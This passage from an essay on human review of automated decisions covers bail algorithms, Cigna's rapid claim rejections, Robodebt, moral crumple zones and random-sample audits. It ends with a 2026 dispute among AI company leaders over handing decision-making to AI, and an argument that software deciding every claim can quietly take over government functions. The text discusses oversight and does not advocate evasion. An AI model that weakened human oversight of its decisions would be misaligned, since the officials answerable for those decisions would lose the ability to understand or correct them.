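Reviewers can also catch a system's errors. A child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used software that scored the risk to each child, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They had other information about the family and the authority to disagree. By contrast, Uber's reviewers in Kraków never spoke to the drivers, and an officer who checks a name for 20 seconds has hardly any information beyond what the software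 provides.

### Overrides that make things worse

A reviewer who often disagrees with the software is not necessarily a good one. In the hiring research, managers who overruled a job test more often got worse results, and something similar happens in courts.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, 2023) studied US judges who decided on bail with the help of an algorithm's risk prediction. When they overrode the algorithm's recommendation, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to use relevant information the algorithm lacked, and reacted less to striking details.

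Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reached a similar conclusion in a wider review of 106 experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, humans working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve results where humans alone were better than the AI, and to worsen results where the AI alone was better.

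Many of the systems in these experiments are now old, and better software probably makes it harder for a person to improve on its decisions. But people may want a review because they have a fact the software never had, such as a payslip or a doctor's letter, and the averages don't account for this. A judge who overrides a prediction on a hunch has no new evidence. An agency could therefore let reviewers override freely when they can point to a missing or incorrect fact, and track how often their other overrides turn out well.

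### 1.2 seconds per claim

People can also sign off on decisions without exercising the judgment the law requires. Many US states require a doctor to be involved before a health insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds. ProPublica and the news service The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had first picked out claims where the treatment did not match a list of approved diagnoses. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 rejections took about ten seconds.

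At that speed, the 300,000 rejections took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Doctors who sign 50 claims at once do not review any of them, so the average does not describe quick reviews.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that the system was a simple code-matching tool that did not use AI and mainly helped it pay routine claims faster. It also said no patient lost treatment, because the check happened afterwards. These points have some force, since a doctor may have nothing to add when a claim plainly carries the wrong code. But patients still received the bills, and a simple comparison of codes cannot show whether an unusual patient needed a test. According to ProPublica, Cigna had estimated that only about 5 per cent of patients would appeal.

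Reviewing automated decisions properly takes staff time. At the height of Robodebt, Australia's welfare department sent out about 20,000 notices a week. Reviewing each one for half an hour would take 10,000 hours a week, or about 270 people working 37 hours each. The table shows how many reviewers would be needed if they spent less time on each notice.

| Time per decision | Full-time reviewers for 20,000 decisions a week |
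|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 270 |
| 5 minutes | 45 |
| 1 minute | 9 |
| 1.2 seconds | One person for less than seven hours |

Human review takes a lot of people, but governments can afford it when the decisions matter. Assuming each reviewer cost A$100,000 a year, a half-hour review would have cost about A$26 per Robodebt notice. The average debt was about A$4,000, so the department could easily have paid for proper reviews.

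### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes people who are blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The people blamed for the failure protect the reputation of the technology and its makers.

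Elish's examples include Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. The autopilot switched off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots lost control of the aircraft. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish argues that automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand, then returned control to them at the worst possible moment.

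A 2018 crash in Arizona fits the pattern less well. One of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. US accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. The driver was at fault, but Uber had relied on one person to watch a machine that rarely needed help, a task people do badly.

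Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, describe a human resources employee whose managers expect everyone to use a program that rates applicants. The employee has had too little training to know that the program is unsuitable for some jobs. A rejected candidate may be entitled to an explanation, but the employee cannot honestly give a good reason for the rejection. The managers who set the deadlines and did not provide enough training do not have to explain anything to the candidate.

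A right to human intervention can make this worse if it only adds another person to sign off on the decision. To avoid that, reviewers should be answerable for what they could have found out in the time they had, and whoever set their workload for giving them enough time.

### Does every decision need its own reviewer?

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that at sufficient speed nobody can be responsible for individual decisions any more. They write about software companies, where AI agents produce changes to a program, automated checks test them, and a human approves each one. Their argument compares two rates:

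- *G* is the number of decisions per week that need approval.
- *H* is the number that a reviewer can properly understand in a week.

While *G* is no greater than *H*, the reviewer knows what they are approving. Once *G* exceeds *H* by a factor that depends on the work, the reviewer stops examining decisions and relies on signs such as a green tick from the automated checks. The reviewer still has the authority to approve decisions, but nobody has both that authority and the capacity to understand them. Romanchuk and Bondar call this a responsibility vacuum. Having more decisions than people can follow is enough to cause it, even if no rule is broken and no program is faulty.

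If each review takes half an hour, one person can do 74 a week (*H*), and 20,000 decisions is 270 times that. Hiring 270 people would solve the problem, but not if the software then produced 200,000 decisions. Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that more automated checks make matters worse, because busy reviewers look at the results of the checks instead of the work itself. This is plausible, and the mammography experiment gives it some support, but a check can also lower *G* by settling the easy cases and sending people only the doubtful ones. The paper includes no measurements showing which effect is larger.

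The argument rests on a stated assumption that each decision needs its own approval and nobody is responsible for whole batches. Robodebt shows why this assumption matters. One official with the authority to stop the scheme could have seen that averaging was wrong by spending an afternoon on one calculation and one legal question, without studying 20,000 files a week. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that making someone responsible for a batch or a whole system is one solution. The others are to slow the software down, or to let it decide openly and hold the organisation liable.

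Making someone responsible for a whole batch of decisions works when the same fault affects many of them, but not when the fault lies in a fact peculiar to one person, such as an amputation that explains why someone has no foot problems, or a closed road that explains a driver's detour. Somebody has to look individually at the cases where such facts are likely to matter, but not at the others.

Even where reviewers cannot keep up, there is rarely a responsibility gap, because someone decided how many decisions the software would make and how many reviewers to hire. A manager who gives a reviewer 1.2 seconds per case can tell, without understanding any of the cases, that nobody is reviewing them.

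### Checking the system instead of the case

Individual rights help only the people who use them. Suppose 1,000 of 20,000 weekly decisions are wrongful refusals. If 5 per cent of the people wrongly refused ask for a review and all of them win, 950 wrongful refusals remain. Cigna expected 5 per cent to appeal.

Checking a random sample takes fewer reviewers than checking every decision, and anyone's case can be selected. Spending half an hour on each of 400 decisions takes 200 hours a week, which requires five or six reviewers instead of 270. If 5 per cent of all decisions are wrong, the sample will usually put the figure between 3 and 7 per cent. A fault that affects only 20 people a week is harder to find. A single weekly sample will miss it about two times in three, but 13 weekly samples will almost certainly include at least one case. The agency can then search its records for everyone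 affected by the same fault.

Some harms appear only in such totals, so an appeal against a single decision would not expose them. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that a welfare system can disadvantage a group through thousands of decisions that each look defensible alone.

An audit by outsiders adds independence only if the auditors can demand what they need. Loi and Spielkamp compared 16 guidelines on AI in public administration and found that several describe something like auditing. They also found the debate unclear about what auditors are entitled to see and what they should look for. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues examined 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found only 18 published audits. The law covers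 tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, and employers decide whether theirs does. A company can therefore avoid the audit by saying that its recruiters make the decisions, much as it can avoid Article 22 by saying that its decisions are not "solely" automated.

Green would require approval before an agency starts using a system. The agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review the plan. For Robodebt, this would have made the legal question public in 2015. But it could delay useful systems for years, so it makes more sense for software that cuts off benefits than for software that sorts letters.

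Collective court cases can stop a system that is already running. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legal basis for SyRI, a Dutch program that combined government data to look for welfare fraud. Civil society groups and a trade union had brought the case. The court found that the law was too opaque and intruded too far on private life, so the groups did not have to prove that the program had wrongly accused any particular person.

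Individual complaints remain useful even where these remedies exist, because auditors mainly find the faults they look for, and a complaint can reveal one that nobody had thought of.

### Decisions that only a human should make

All these remedies would let software decide as long as someone checks it well enough. Engin and colleagues argue that even well-checked software should not make decisions in what they call the "non-delegable core" of government. These decisions involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. Their examples include bail, child protection and welfare decisions.

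The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Engin and colleagues argue instead that exercising public power over someone requires a person who decides, bears responsibility, and can face sanctions or removal, which even a perfect program could not satisfy. They also expect the pressure to delegate to grow as software improves, because officials find it harder to question a system that is nearly always right.

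They answer three objections:

- Humans write the rules that the software follows. This does not help with situations that the rule-writers never imagined.
- A second AI system could supervise the first. This makes the chain longer but still does not end with a responsible person.
- Software can be more consistent and easier to inspect than officials. They agree, but say that this improves the decision without providing anyone who answers for it.

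The reply to the third objection is less convincing than the others. Under Bovens's definition, a minister who must explain an automated system to parliament and can lose office over it is accountable for its decisions. Engin and colleagues want someone present in each act of deciding, but doctors were present in the Cigna decisions too. The categories Engin and colleagues use are also very wide. Coercive power, for example, includes speed cameras, and few people would want a magistrate to consider every ticket before it is sent.

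Insisting on a human may lead to a worse decision, as the bail study suggests. That risk seems worth accepting when a decision can take away someone's liberty or children, because money cannot restore the lost years and the important facts are often ones that no form covers. Such decisions are also few enough for people to make properly. If a country had 500 of them a week and each took ten hours, it would need about 135 decision-makers, half as many as it would take to review Robodebt's notices quickly.

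The leaders of AI companies have argued in public about delegating much more to AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

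Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The three leaders' public positions are closer than their quarrel suggests, since none of them proposed that AI should rule. Amodei's distinction works well for a car, whose task ends when the passenger gets out, but less well for software that decides a whole country's benefit claims. Each claim is a task, but whoever sets the rules for all of them is governing. If officials can no longer understand or change those rules, the software has taken over part of the government by deciding individual claims.
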